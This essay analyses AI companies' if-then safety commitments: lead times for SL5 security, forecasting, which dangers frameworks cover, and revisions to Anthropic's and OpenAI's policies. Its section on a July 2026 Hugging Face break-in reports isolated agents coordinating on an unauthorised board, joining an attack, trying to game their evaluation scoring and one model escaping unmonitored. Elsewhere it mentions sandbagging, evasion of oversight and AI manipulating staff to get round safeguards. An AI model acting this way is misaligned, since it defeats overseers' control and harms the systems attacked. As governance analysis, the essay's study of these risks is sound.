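Thiergart also helps to lead the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that wants AI companies to be able to reach the highest level by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only measures that organisations must plan years ahead, because achieving SL5 by then "requires starting now". A company can't quickly convert an ordinary data centre into one that blocks stray electronic emissions. The company also needs AI chips that can protect a model even if someone has taken over the computer around them. Chip makers need years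 to develop such features, and a customer that doesn't ask for them during the design stage can't add them later.

The Task Force's schedule implies a lead time of three to four years if all goes well. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an online essay, suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Both figures are rough guesses about something nobody has built. Companies may also be unable to solve some of the problems. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has planted to corrupt a model.

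### Safeguards outside the laboratory

A developer controls its own filters and data centres, but some of the most useful protection depends on other people. One example is DNA order screening, in which companies that make genetic material check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous organism. Several large suppliers agreed on a common screening procedure in 2009, and the American government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House tried to make screening a condition of federal research funding, and in May 2025 a new administration ordered a revision of those rules. The technology existed throughout, and most of the delay came from getting competing companies and successive governments to require it.

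Patching software is a safeguard against cyberattacks that can take years. If AI models become very good at finding software flaws, hospitals, power stations and banks will need to repair those flaws quickly. RAND gives examples of how slow repairs can be. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware broke into systems through flaws made public between 2010 and 2012. Hackers got into LastPass, a password storage company, through a program on an employee's home computer for which a fix had been available for more than two years. These are extreme cases, and many organisations install updates within days. But attackers look for the slowest organisations, so the lead time that matters is how long those organisations take to patch.

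An AI developer can't promise that other people's computers will be up to date, only that it will hold a model back until they are or give defenders access first. Either way, it needs some idea of how long the repairs will take. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who often have to test and approve the tools and coordinate with others before using them on critical systems.

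### The lead time nobody knows

Alignment research has no target that engineers could schedule. Anthropic warned in its first policy that meeting its higher safety levels might "require research or technical breakthroughs" to show that a model was safe. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that some of the main risks may not appear until AI systems are highly advanced, which makes them hard to study beforehand. He saw a real chance that researchers would understand these risks very well, perhaps because AI had sped up their work, but also a real chance that they would have only an educated guess.

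If AI does most of the alignment research, the time needed to build a safeguard will depend on how capable the AI is. A safeguard that human researchers would need ten years to develop might take two with good AI assistance. But the same AI could also speed up capabilities research, which would bring the danger sooner. A developer relying on this help has to forecast which kind of research will speed up more, and it can't learn that from a forecast of dates or of the general rate of progress.

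Some of the delay arises because the whole field's science is immature. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, estimated that reaching a mature understanding of AI's risks and how to manage them "could easily take decades", as it has in other industries. He recommended introducing imperfect measures early and revising them often, as technology companies do with their products.

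That approach suits classifiers, because a developer can update software every week, and a filter that stops most attackers is useful while engineers improve it. It works much less well for a secure data centre. RAND warns that strong security in one area does not make up for a gap in another, since a thief needs only one way in. The walls and chips are also hard to change once installed.

### Two years for a longer job

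Anthropic faced this problem with the levels above ASL-3. Its old policy gave few details about them, but Karnofsky says staff generally understood them to require protecting the weights against state-backed attacks, and perhaps equally strong protection against jailbreaks. In February 2026 he wrote that the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of crossing the relevant capability thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such safeguards in that time unless Anthropic paused development, possibly for years, or prioritized security so far above everything else that the effect would be similar.

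Karnofsky led the rewriting of the policy and is married to Anthropic's president, so he is not a neutral source. But his account of the task's difficulty agrees with RAND's, and the SL5 Task Force, which wants companies to attempt the task, also expects it to take until 2028 or 2029.

Karnofsky compares how soon the thresholds might be reached with how long the safeguards would take to build. If Anthropic's leaders had expected to reach the thresholds in 15 years, the company could have kept its old promise and started building. Because they thought two years was a realistic possibility, the promise looked like a commitment to a long pause that competitors would probably not join. Karnofsky also gave other reasons for changing the policy, including his view that unilateral promises to pause had never been a good idea. Still, a forecast of dates helped to undo the commitment, which supporters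 had valued because it did not require such a forecast.

The forecast was roughly right for at least one danger. In February, Anthropic recommended that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4 once AI could greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Its own plan was less definite and included "moonshot" research into unconventional ways to reach very high security. Less than nine months later, the company declared it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

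Anthropic now prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky found that staff had worked urgently towards ASL-3, but the next level seemed so daunting and abstract that they could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon. An achievable goal probably makes a company work harder. But it also changes the commitment, which originally based the safeguard on the danger and required the developer to wait until the safeguard was ready. If the developer chooses safeguards it can finish in the time available, they may be too weak for the danger when it comes.

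### When to start

Suppose a safeguard takes four years to build. A developer can start now, or wait a year and then decide again. Waiting saves the developer 1 unit, perhaps because the first year's spending might turn out to be unnecessary. If the dangerous capability arrives before the safeguard is ready, the expected harm is 20 units for each year without it.

Starting now means that the safeguard will be ready in year four. Starting next year means year five. If the capability arrives at any time in the first four years, the delay adds exactly one year of exposure. It makes no difference whether the capability arrives in year one or year three, because either way the safeguard comes a year later than it could have. If the capability arrives after year five, the delay does no harm. The developer should therefore begin now if:

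probability that the capability arrives within the lead time × harm of a year's exposure > saving from waiting a year

With these figures, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 20, or about 5 per cent. It is slightly lower in practice, because a capability that arrives during the fifth year would also cause some extra exposure.

People with different timelines can now disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks the capability has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, or about 8 per cent over four years, would start building the safeguard, while someone who thinks the chance is 1 per cent a year, or about 4 per cent over four years, would wait. A trigger can't settle this disagreement, because both people have to decide years before it would fire.

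| Chance of arrival each year | Within 1 year | Within 4 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 18.3% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 34.4% | 65.1% |

With a cut-off of 5 per cent, only the last of these four people would start work now on a safeguard that takes one year to build. Two would start now if it took four years, and three if it took ten. A long lead time therefore requires a forecast of when the danger will arrive, but a rough forecast may be enough, because almost everyone who takes the danger seriously will think it could arrive within ten years.

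This works only if slow safeguards cost no more than quick ones, but they usually cost more. Nevo expects a full-scale SL5 data centre to cost tens of billions of dollars. If waiting a year saved 8 instead of 1, the cut-off would be 40 per cent. None of the four people would then start on a four-year safeguard, and only the one with the shortest timeline would start on a ten-year one.

Two people with the same timeline can also disagree about when to start because they expect the work to take different amounts of time. At 1 per cent a year, someone who thinks alignment will take ten years should start now, while someone who thinks it will take four should wait. The parties also have to forecast lead time, which is missing from the usual argument for if-then commitments.

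The harm in the formula also depends on who is deciding. Nevo points out that AI companies would suffer only a fraction of the damage from a stolen or sabotaged model. If a company counts only a tenth of the harm, its cut-off rises from 5 to 50 per cent. Even with the same forecast as the public, it could start building the safeguard years later than the public would want.

### Whether uncertainty is a reason to wait

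Economists have studied the similar question of when a firm should begin a project that takes years to complete. The standard advice is that a firm unsure of future demand should often wait, because it may learn that the project would lose money. In 1987 Saman Majd and Robert Pindyck examined projects that can be built only at a limited speed and that earn nothing until they are finished. They found that the building time made uncertainty an even stronger reason to wait, although the firm in their model could stop partway. A sceptic about AI risk can argue similarly that a company should not begin a costly four-year programme while it is so unclear whether anyone will need it.

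In 1996, by contrast, Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange found that when projects take a long time to build, more uncertainty can lead a firm to invest sooner. In their model, a firm that waits for prices to rise before it starts building misses profits during construction. A firm that started early is ready to profit if prices rise, and can abandon the project if they fall.

For an AI safeguard, the early arrival of the danger corresponds to high prices. A developer that waits for proof will be exposed for the whole lead time, while one that starts now can cancel the work if it learns that the danger is remote. This favours starting early if cancelling costs little. A developer that has spent a year designing a secure facility and negotiating with chip makers can stop without losing much. Once it has paid for the building, it has much less to gain from stopping, so Majd and Pindyck's caution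 matters more at that stage.

Both models concern profits that rise and fall with the market, and neither gives a probability at which AI developers should act. But they show that waiting because of uncertainty is a poor general rule when building takes years.

### Forecasts written into the commitments

Some frameworks already require developers to act on forecasts. OpenAI's first framework required the company to strengthen its security if its models had reached the High level of risk "or are forecasted to reach" it, and in the forecast case to finish by the time the models reached that level. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes this passage and a similar one on releasing models. Starting work on the basis of a forecast is sensible when a safeguard is slow to build. But OpenAI did not specify how far ahead to forecast. Almost any capability is forecast to arrive eventually, so without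 a time limit the company could decide for itself when the duty began.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explicitly asks developers to define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and can draw on surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies. Developers must also explain their assumptions. An example framework that METR (2025) drafted for companies to adapt, based mainly on the Code, has a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

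The Code therefore combines conditional commitments with date forecasts. Each company submits its own estimate, so the parties don't have to agree, and the regulator can compare the estimates with the safeguards' lead times. If a developer expects to reach a tier in 18 months and the safeguard takes three years, the regulator can ask about the gap before anyone has built the model.

Companies have a reason to choose late dates for these estimates, because an early date implies expensive work. The Code treats information about future developments as subject to change, so a company can revise its estimate without breaking a promise. Regulators could still compare the estimates with what happened and learn which companies usually expect progress later than it arrives.

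### Separating preparation from activation

Preparation can have its own, earlier trigger, as it does in planning for flood barriers that take decades to build, but this works only for safeguards that take a few months, not for SL5. Suppose again that danger begins at 160-hour tasks, and consider just a four-year lead time. If time horizons double every 207 days, preparation should begin when models can do 72-minute tasks. If they double every four months, it should begin at tasks of a little over two minutes, and if they double every 89 days, at tasks of about seven seconds. A developer can't learn much about when the danger will come from test results that far below it, so setting such a trigger amounts to choosing a start date.

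The SL5 Task Force improves on this idea by asking companies to do the slow work early, so that they could activate the full protection within six months of deciding to. With a four-month doubling time, a six-month activation period would require a trigger at about 57-hour tasks, where a test might give useful results. Companies could then make a conditional promise about activation and decide on preparation separately, based on dates.

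Thiergart and colleagues rely on such dates to explain why companies may soon need SL5. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be building its successors within one or two years. Someone who rejected both forecasts could accept the activation trigger and still refuse to pay for the preparation.

The argument is easier to make if preparation is cheap. If the early work costs 0.1 a year instead of 1, the cut-off falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and even the person who puts the danger at 0.5 per cent a year would pay for it. Nevo recommends starting with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities that could run finished models but not train new ones. In an emergency, they could also house a model whose danger became clear only after training. He argues that developing these tools would not by itself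 slow AI progress, since nobody would have to use them yet. Using them would slow it, because the Task Force's draft disconnects companies' development networks from the internet, and its limits on moving data might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

### Safeguards with more than one use

In his primer, Karnofsky suggests that developers need not predict each danger exactly, because some safeguards help against many of them. Strong security for model weights helps whether a thief wants to use the model for a biological weapon, a cyberattack or AI research. For example, a sceptic might give each of three independent dangers only a 2 per cent chance of arriving within four years, below the 5 per cent cut-off. The chance that at least one will arrive is nearly 6 per cent, so a safeguard that works against all three is worth starting.

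Some safeguards are worth having even if no AI model ever becomes dangerous. DNA screening hinders terrorists with ordinary training, patching software helps protect against human hackers, and every AI company wants to keep its model weights from competitors. A developer or government can start work on measures like these without forecasting AI capabilities.

The same reasoning supports SL5 less well. The risk of ordinary commercial theft does not justify cutting researchers off from the internet, so a company that does so is betting that a particular kind of attacker will appear at a particular time. Karnofsky has also come to doubt that protecting weights deserves so much priority. He worries that Anthropic, by focusing on it, may have neglected less glamorous security work that would help against a wider range of threats.

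A thief may not need the weights either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. A rival state that learned the methods could train its own model, although it would still need the computing power. The protection a company spends four years building for its weights might therefore guard against only some of the ways the danger could spread.

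### What a pause can do about long lead times

A pause still works as a last resort when every forecast has been wrong. Suppose a capability arrives in two years and its safeguard takes four years to build. A developer that began work on the safeguard today would have to pause for two years. If it began only when a trigger fired, six months before the capability arrived, it would have to pause for three and a half. The public would be equally safe from that developer's model either way, provided that the developer could store or delete the model safely, or had stopped before creating it.

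A pause clause also changes the developer's calculation, because each extra year's delay in building the safeguard now means another year of pausing. If the developer counts a year's pause as a loss of 4, it will start early only when it thinks the chance of needing the safeguard that early is above 25 per cent. The public can tolerate optimism about that chance as long as the developer really does pause. The promise gets harder to keep the longer the safeguard takes, though. A company might accept losing three months to a competitor, but a pause of three and a half years could put it out of business.

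Nobody can say how long a pause for alignment research would last. Researchers could use the time to study existing models without racing against new ones. But if Karnofsky is right that some risks appear only in more advanced systems, a complete halt might also keep researchers from finding out what they need to fix. The developer would then have to decide whether to build a slightly more capable model to learn how to make it safe, which would require forecasting how dangerous that model was likely to be.

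## Is the choice of which dangers to cover itself a forecast?

A developer sets thresholds, runs tests and prepares safeguards only for the dangers its framework covers. Someone has to choose those dangers first, and that choice is a threat forecast, because leaving a danger out implies that it is unlikely, bearable or easy to deal with later.

### What the main frameworks cover

In December 2025, safety frameworks most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Fewer frameworks covered persuasion or loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

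| Document | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (2026) | Yes | Studied under version 2.2, without a threshold | Yes | No | Yes, as harm from misbehaving models |
| Google's framework, version 3.1 (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but exploratory |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Research only |
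| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Yes | Yes | No separate category | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Yes | Yes | As a source of loss of control | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI appears twice because it has one framework of its own design and another for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its obligations under Californian and European rules. The EU Code requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four named risks, including manipulation and loss of control.

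Other companies' lists vary more. In December 2025 Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while the chip maker NVIDIA also included large-scale unlawful discrimination. Cohere left out AI systems that copy themselves because it considered research on the danger still immature. Google included misalignment despite the same immature research, but called its thresholds exploratory.

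Companies rarely explain why they leave some dangers out. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four areas of risk. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10 per cent for justifying their exclusions.

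### How a danger gets in

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, noted that companies had published thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them, and he suggested five criteria. There should be a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm. The safeguards should be hard to build, since a developer can adopt easy ones at once. The potential damage should be very high, meaning a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The description should be exact enough to guide the hardest tests anyone could run in practice. Finally, the capability should be one that "might emerge relatively soon".

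That last criterion is a date forecast. Karnofsky calls predicting future capabilities "a fraught exercise" and relies on rough rules instead. He mostly considers abilities that some humans already have, and he imagines an AI that works through a computer, as a remote employee would. These rules avoid naming a year, but they still exclude dangers that seem far off. Two people who disagree about timelines could therefore disagree about which dangers to list before they discuss thresholds.

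His damage estimates are also forecasts, and he presents them as tentative. For biological weapons, he points to Covid-19, which cost trillions of dollars. For cyberattacks, he cites a much smaller precedent, the 2017 NotPetya attack, which did an estimated $10 billion in damage, and he thinks the case for costly safeguards is probably weaker there. For persuasion, he cannot put a figure on the harm. For automated AI research, he describes the worst outcomes as speculative and highly debatable, though some people think they include extinction.

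OpenAI's framework covers a danger only if it meets five criteria, which The Decoder lists as plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2025, Elon Musk's xAI set a much lower threshold for misuse, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Another cyberattack as damaging as NotPetya would exceed xAI's threshold tenfold but fall far short of OpenAI's. So two companies could agree on what AI-assisted hackers will do and still disagree about whether a framework should cover it.

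Both sets of criteria also require a forecast of how well society would respond. Karnofsky uses fraud as an example. An AI model might be very useful to fraudsters, but after the first incidents banks would invest in better detection, so the total damage might stay modest.

Suppose that AI-assisted fraud and an engineered disease would each cause $200 billion in damage if nobody responded, and that preventing either would cost $50 billion, including the benefits lost by restricting the model. If banks can avert 90 per cent of the fraud damage once they see the first cases, only $20 billion remains, and prevention isn't worth the cost. If doctors can avert only 20 per cent of the damage from the disease, $160 billion remains, and prevention is worthwhile. But if banks can avert only 60 per cent, $80 billion remains, and fraud should be covered too. The decision to cover fraud therefore depends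 on a prediction of how well banks will respond, which can't be obtained by testing the model.

### Persuasion, dropped and restored

Such judgements can vary a lot, as with persuasion. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, OpenAI listed persuasion among the risks it planned to track. Its later framework graded models on their ability to change people's minds. A model would reach High if its content was as persuasive as someone able to shift opinion across a country, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

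OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presented the revision as a sharper focus on "the specific risks that matter most". OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on its rules against political manipulation and on misuse investigations. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole divided safety experts, some of whom praised its greater attention to AI systems that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

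OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion had failed. If the harm was hard to measure, a good experiment could reverse the decision, but if it was too small, new evidence about how persuasive models are might change nothing.

Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. The threshold covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. In 2026 OpenAI restored manipulation to its framework for regulators, but not to its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote the document for regulators to satisfy legal requirements, so its own forecast had apparently not changed.

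In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations make this stronger evidence than a survey of opinions, because agreeing with a statement costs nothing.

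Hackenburg also led an earlier study, published in *Science* in 2025, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Extra training for persuasion and better instructions increased the models' influence more than tailoring arguments to each person did. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Karnofsky had proposed a threshold for persuasion that AI would cross if it greatly increased the number of people persuaded per dollar. The canvassing result suggests that models may have crossed it. Suppose a canvasser's conversation costs $8, an AI conversation costs 10 cents, and the AI is three times as effective. The AI then persuades 240 times as many people per dollar. But how dangerous this capability is depends heavily on the cost of getting people's attention, which a campaign has to win, whereas people in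 an experiment have already agreed to take part. If getting attention adds $5 to each AI conversation, and the canvasser's $8 already includes it, the AI's advantage shrinks to less than fivefold.

The link to catastrophe is even weaker. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists sceptical of claims of imminent AI catastrophe, predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They criticised an earlier experiment in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, pointing out that people often donate willingly. The same objection applies to the canvassing result, since raising more money for a good cause doesn't show that a model could persuade an engineer to disable a security system.

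Karnofsky includes that second kind of persuasion among the risks of extreme capabilities. An AI system with harmful aims might manipulate a developer's staff into helping it get around safety measures. He wanted to track ordinary political persuasion partly as an early warning of this, since it is much easier to measure. On that view, the 2026 result justifies a closer look at manipulation even though it does not show a catastrophic danger. OpenAI's decision to drop the category could still be right about severity, but it is now harder to defend by arguing that nobody can measure persuasion.

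Karnofsky also considered that restrictions might make matters worse. If developers forbid political persuasion, only people who steal models or break the rules will use it. He suggested that in some cases the best response might be to let everyone use it. A commitment that lists persuasion therefore also needs a forecast of whether its safeguard will help.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested the lists in a different way. According to OpenAI, the attack came from a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber requests. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be mainly trying to work out how the evaluation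 would score them.

OpenAI's list included cyberattack, so the company had not overlooked it. But the High level mostly concerned what outsiders might do with a released model. At that level the framework required safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. Only the Critical level required safeguards against the model's dangers throughout development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. The first model OpenAI rated Critical was Astra, in September, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Astra had not been involved in the break-in.

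The agents' behaviour nevertheless resembled part of the Critical description, which includes sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. If Hugging Face was well protected, which is debatable, OpenAI had underrated its models. Otherwise, models could break into a real company while still below the level at which the strictest rules began.

The listed thresholds also described what a model could do, but much of the trouble in July came from what the agents did without permission. OpenAI placed several related dangers in its "Research Categories", which it studies without setting the same firm requirements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, lists long-range autonomy and sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test) among them. Karnofsky had mentioned planning, coordination and evasion of oversight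 in 2024, but only as possible additions to his six main tripwires. So OpenAI and Karnofsky had both foreseen the danger and ranked it below others.

The break-in also fell far short of the casualties or economic damage that OpenAI defines as severe harm, so one could reasonably conclude that the framework was never meant to prevent an incident of this size. But a small incident can reveal a route to a larger one, and OpenAI did not treat the matter as out of scope. It paused some of its training and said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

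Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. California later sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as calling the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, but it puts the break-in in a category that the EU Code covers and that OpenAI's main framework had left to research.

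### Can an incomplete list still protect people?

Supporters of if-then commitments can answer that the list of dangers need not be complete. Strong security for model weights protects against dangers that nobody has named, and Karnofsky uses some tripwires to stand in for others. He expects AI systems to automate AI research before research in robotics or surveillance, because developers are working hardest on it and experiments give quick results. If he is right, a threshold for AI research would trigger precautions before the other dangers arrived.

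A shared safeguard helps against an unlisted danger only if the listed danger's trigger is reached first. Strict isolation of OpenAI's tests might have prevented the July break-in, but no listed trigger had required enough isolation by then. Some safeguards are also too specialised to cover other dangers. For example, a classifier that blocks advice on biological weapons doesn't stop a model from manipulating voters. The defence works best for broad safeguards with early triggers, and it includes a forecast of the order in which capabilities will appear.

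The other defence is that developers can revise their lists. Karnofsky recommends this for lists of dangers, as he does for safeguards, because thorough research could take years. Google's addition of manipulation and OpenAI's response to the break-in show that companies learn. But developers can also remove a danger from their lists, as OpenAI did with persuasion.

A company can learn from events most easily when the first ones are small. The break-in gave OpenAI a chance to correct its rules before anything worse happened. But OpenAI's criteria favour harms that are immediate or irreversible, and the first such harm may be a catastrophe. For those dangers, a company has to revise its list before an incident occurs, so it must search for threats it has missed.

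In its first framework, OpenAI promised to search continually for "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk". In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to a process for identifying new areas of risk in any of the twelve frameworks they assessed, and every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent on this criterion. They recommend open-ended testing, in which people probe a model without first deciding which danger to look for. Their scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company could be doing such work without getting credit for it. Their assessment also predates the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

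People who fear different dangers could agree to cover all of them. That would help the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one of which cared more about alignment and the other about new lethal technologies. But each extra danger needs its own threat model and tests, and a long list leaves specialists less time for each one. The up-front cost might also make a sceptic refuse the whole agreement.

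### Measuring something other than dangers

One way to avoid choosing dangers is to set thresholds for general capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common standards based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options for the next piece of text, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

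This would cover dangers that no one has thought of, including unexpected combinations of skills. But someone would still have to decide which score is dangerous, and no one can tell from a fall in perplexity from 10 to 9 what a model has learned to do. Companies would also have to measure perplexity on the same text and in a comparable way. The proposal replaces several threat forecasts with one very broad forecast, which may be harder to check.

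Narayanan and Kapoor object to judging risk by capability at all. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argued that the same ability can be harmless or dangerous depending on how people use it. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether the sender will use it for marketing or to steal passwords, because the dangerous part may be a link added afterwards. They would therefore put most protections outside the model, such as in email filters, and make society more resilient.

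The break-in partly supports them. The same models could not have reached Hugging Face from a properly sealed network, so their access mattered as much as their skill. Frameworks can account for this by setting rules for access and monitoring as well as capability. The EU Code already lets developers define risk levels partly by a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave.

Their argument is less convincing for dangers that outside defences cannot contain in time. An email filter can improve after many failures, but one successful release of a contagious pathogen could kill millions of people. Karnofsky accepts that "No AI risk is only about AI", but he thinks developers should prepare for new capabilities to arrive suddenly, while the world still has its present defences. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Anyone choosing between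 these views has to predict how quickly hospitals, banks and governments will improve their defences, as well as what AI models will be able to do.

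## Does the agreement hold once a trigger fires?

A developer that signs an if-then commitment accepts a possible burden later in return for benefits now. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why such promises can fail even when the people making them are sincere. One of their examples is patents. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage them to invent. Once a useful invention exists, the promise has already encouraged the inventor, and the public would gain more if anyone could copy the invention. The government then has a reason to break its promise, even though it has learned nothing new and its aims haven't changed. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*.

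Suppose a company gains 3 units of benefit from promising to pause, because regulators trust it and cautious researchers are willing to work there. It would lose 40 by pausing, and, like the sceptic in the earlier example, it puts the chance of ever needing to pause at 5 per cent. Its expected loss is 2, so it can sign in good faith. If the trigger fires, the company already has its 3 and now faces a loss of 40 if it pauses. It might lose only 25 in trust by breaking the promise openly, and only 5 by disputing the test result or revising a definition.

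On these figures, a company under pressure will try to change the wording before it changes the pause itself. The sceptic agreed easily because he expected never to have to pause, so when the trigger fires he has a strong reason to argue that the test is wrong. People who rely on his promise therefore still need to forecast what he will do when the capability arrives, even though they don't need to forecast when that will be.

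A company may also change a promise for the better reason that it was a mistake. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the company, when it signed, would have wanted others to hold it to the promise in the situation that has since arisen. If so, the change looks like time inconsistency, whereas a company that has discovered that keeping the promise would not reduce the danger is correcting a mistake.

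### A footnote in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protection, Anthropic narrowed the security half of that standard in what it called a minor revision. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government, from the threats it covered. The new text excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model.

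Anthropic argued that a biological weapons catastrophe would probably require many people to have an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft. With automated research, the company worried more about AI systems sabotaging its work than about anyone stealing them. The argument about weapons is reasonable but incomplete, because one employee who put the weights online could give many people an unguarded model.

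Neither argument seems to depend on anything Anthropic learned that month. Karnofsky has since written that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some took it to mean that even technically skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to take the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. His account suggests that the standard was influenced by the lead time as well as the danger. Some critics suspected that Anthropic would have broken its rule if it had left the rule unchanged. That is possible but unproven, because the policy also allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance.

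Anthropic did keep the less demanding part of its commitment by building classifiers to block weapons advice. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. He attributes this less to the threat of a pause than to a public goal that leaders supported, which made it awkward for any department to get in the way.

### From pause clause to recommendation

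If ASL-3 protections were not ready, Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed temporary measures, such as blocking some answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those were inadequate, Anthropic would replace the deployed model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any comparably capable model until its security met the standard.

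Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. This reversed the role of the escape clause, which GovAI noted had already been widened once.

| Version | When Anthropic may go ahead without the full safeguards | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and explain itself publicly where possible |
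| October 2024 to February 2026 | When a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | Admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to act |
| Since February 2026 | Generally, unless it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Explain in its Risk Report why the benefits justify the risks |

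Under the current policy, if Anthropic has such a lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes its lead is significant. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks other companies already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must both approve the report. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

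Anthropic never used its old escape clause, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen". Karnofsky considered keeping the old promise until the company had to invoke the clause, but decided against it because he thought staff would have two conflicting plans to work from. He also expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

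### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky thinks at least some companies close to the frontier would welcome a competitor's pause as an opportunity. For those companies, he rejects the common description of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like all of them to slow down but none dares to do so alone. He also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so a company that falls behind loses influence over the rules.

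Karnofsky's second reason is that he now expects models to stay in the zone of ambiguity for a long time, and he thinks a company that paused during that period would look as if it were raising a false alarm. The 2023 plan had assumed that a threshold could come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough for the evidence to persuade governments.

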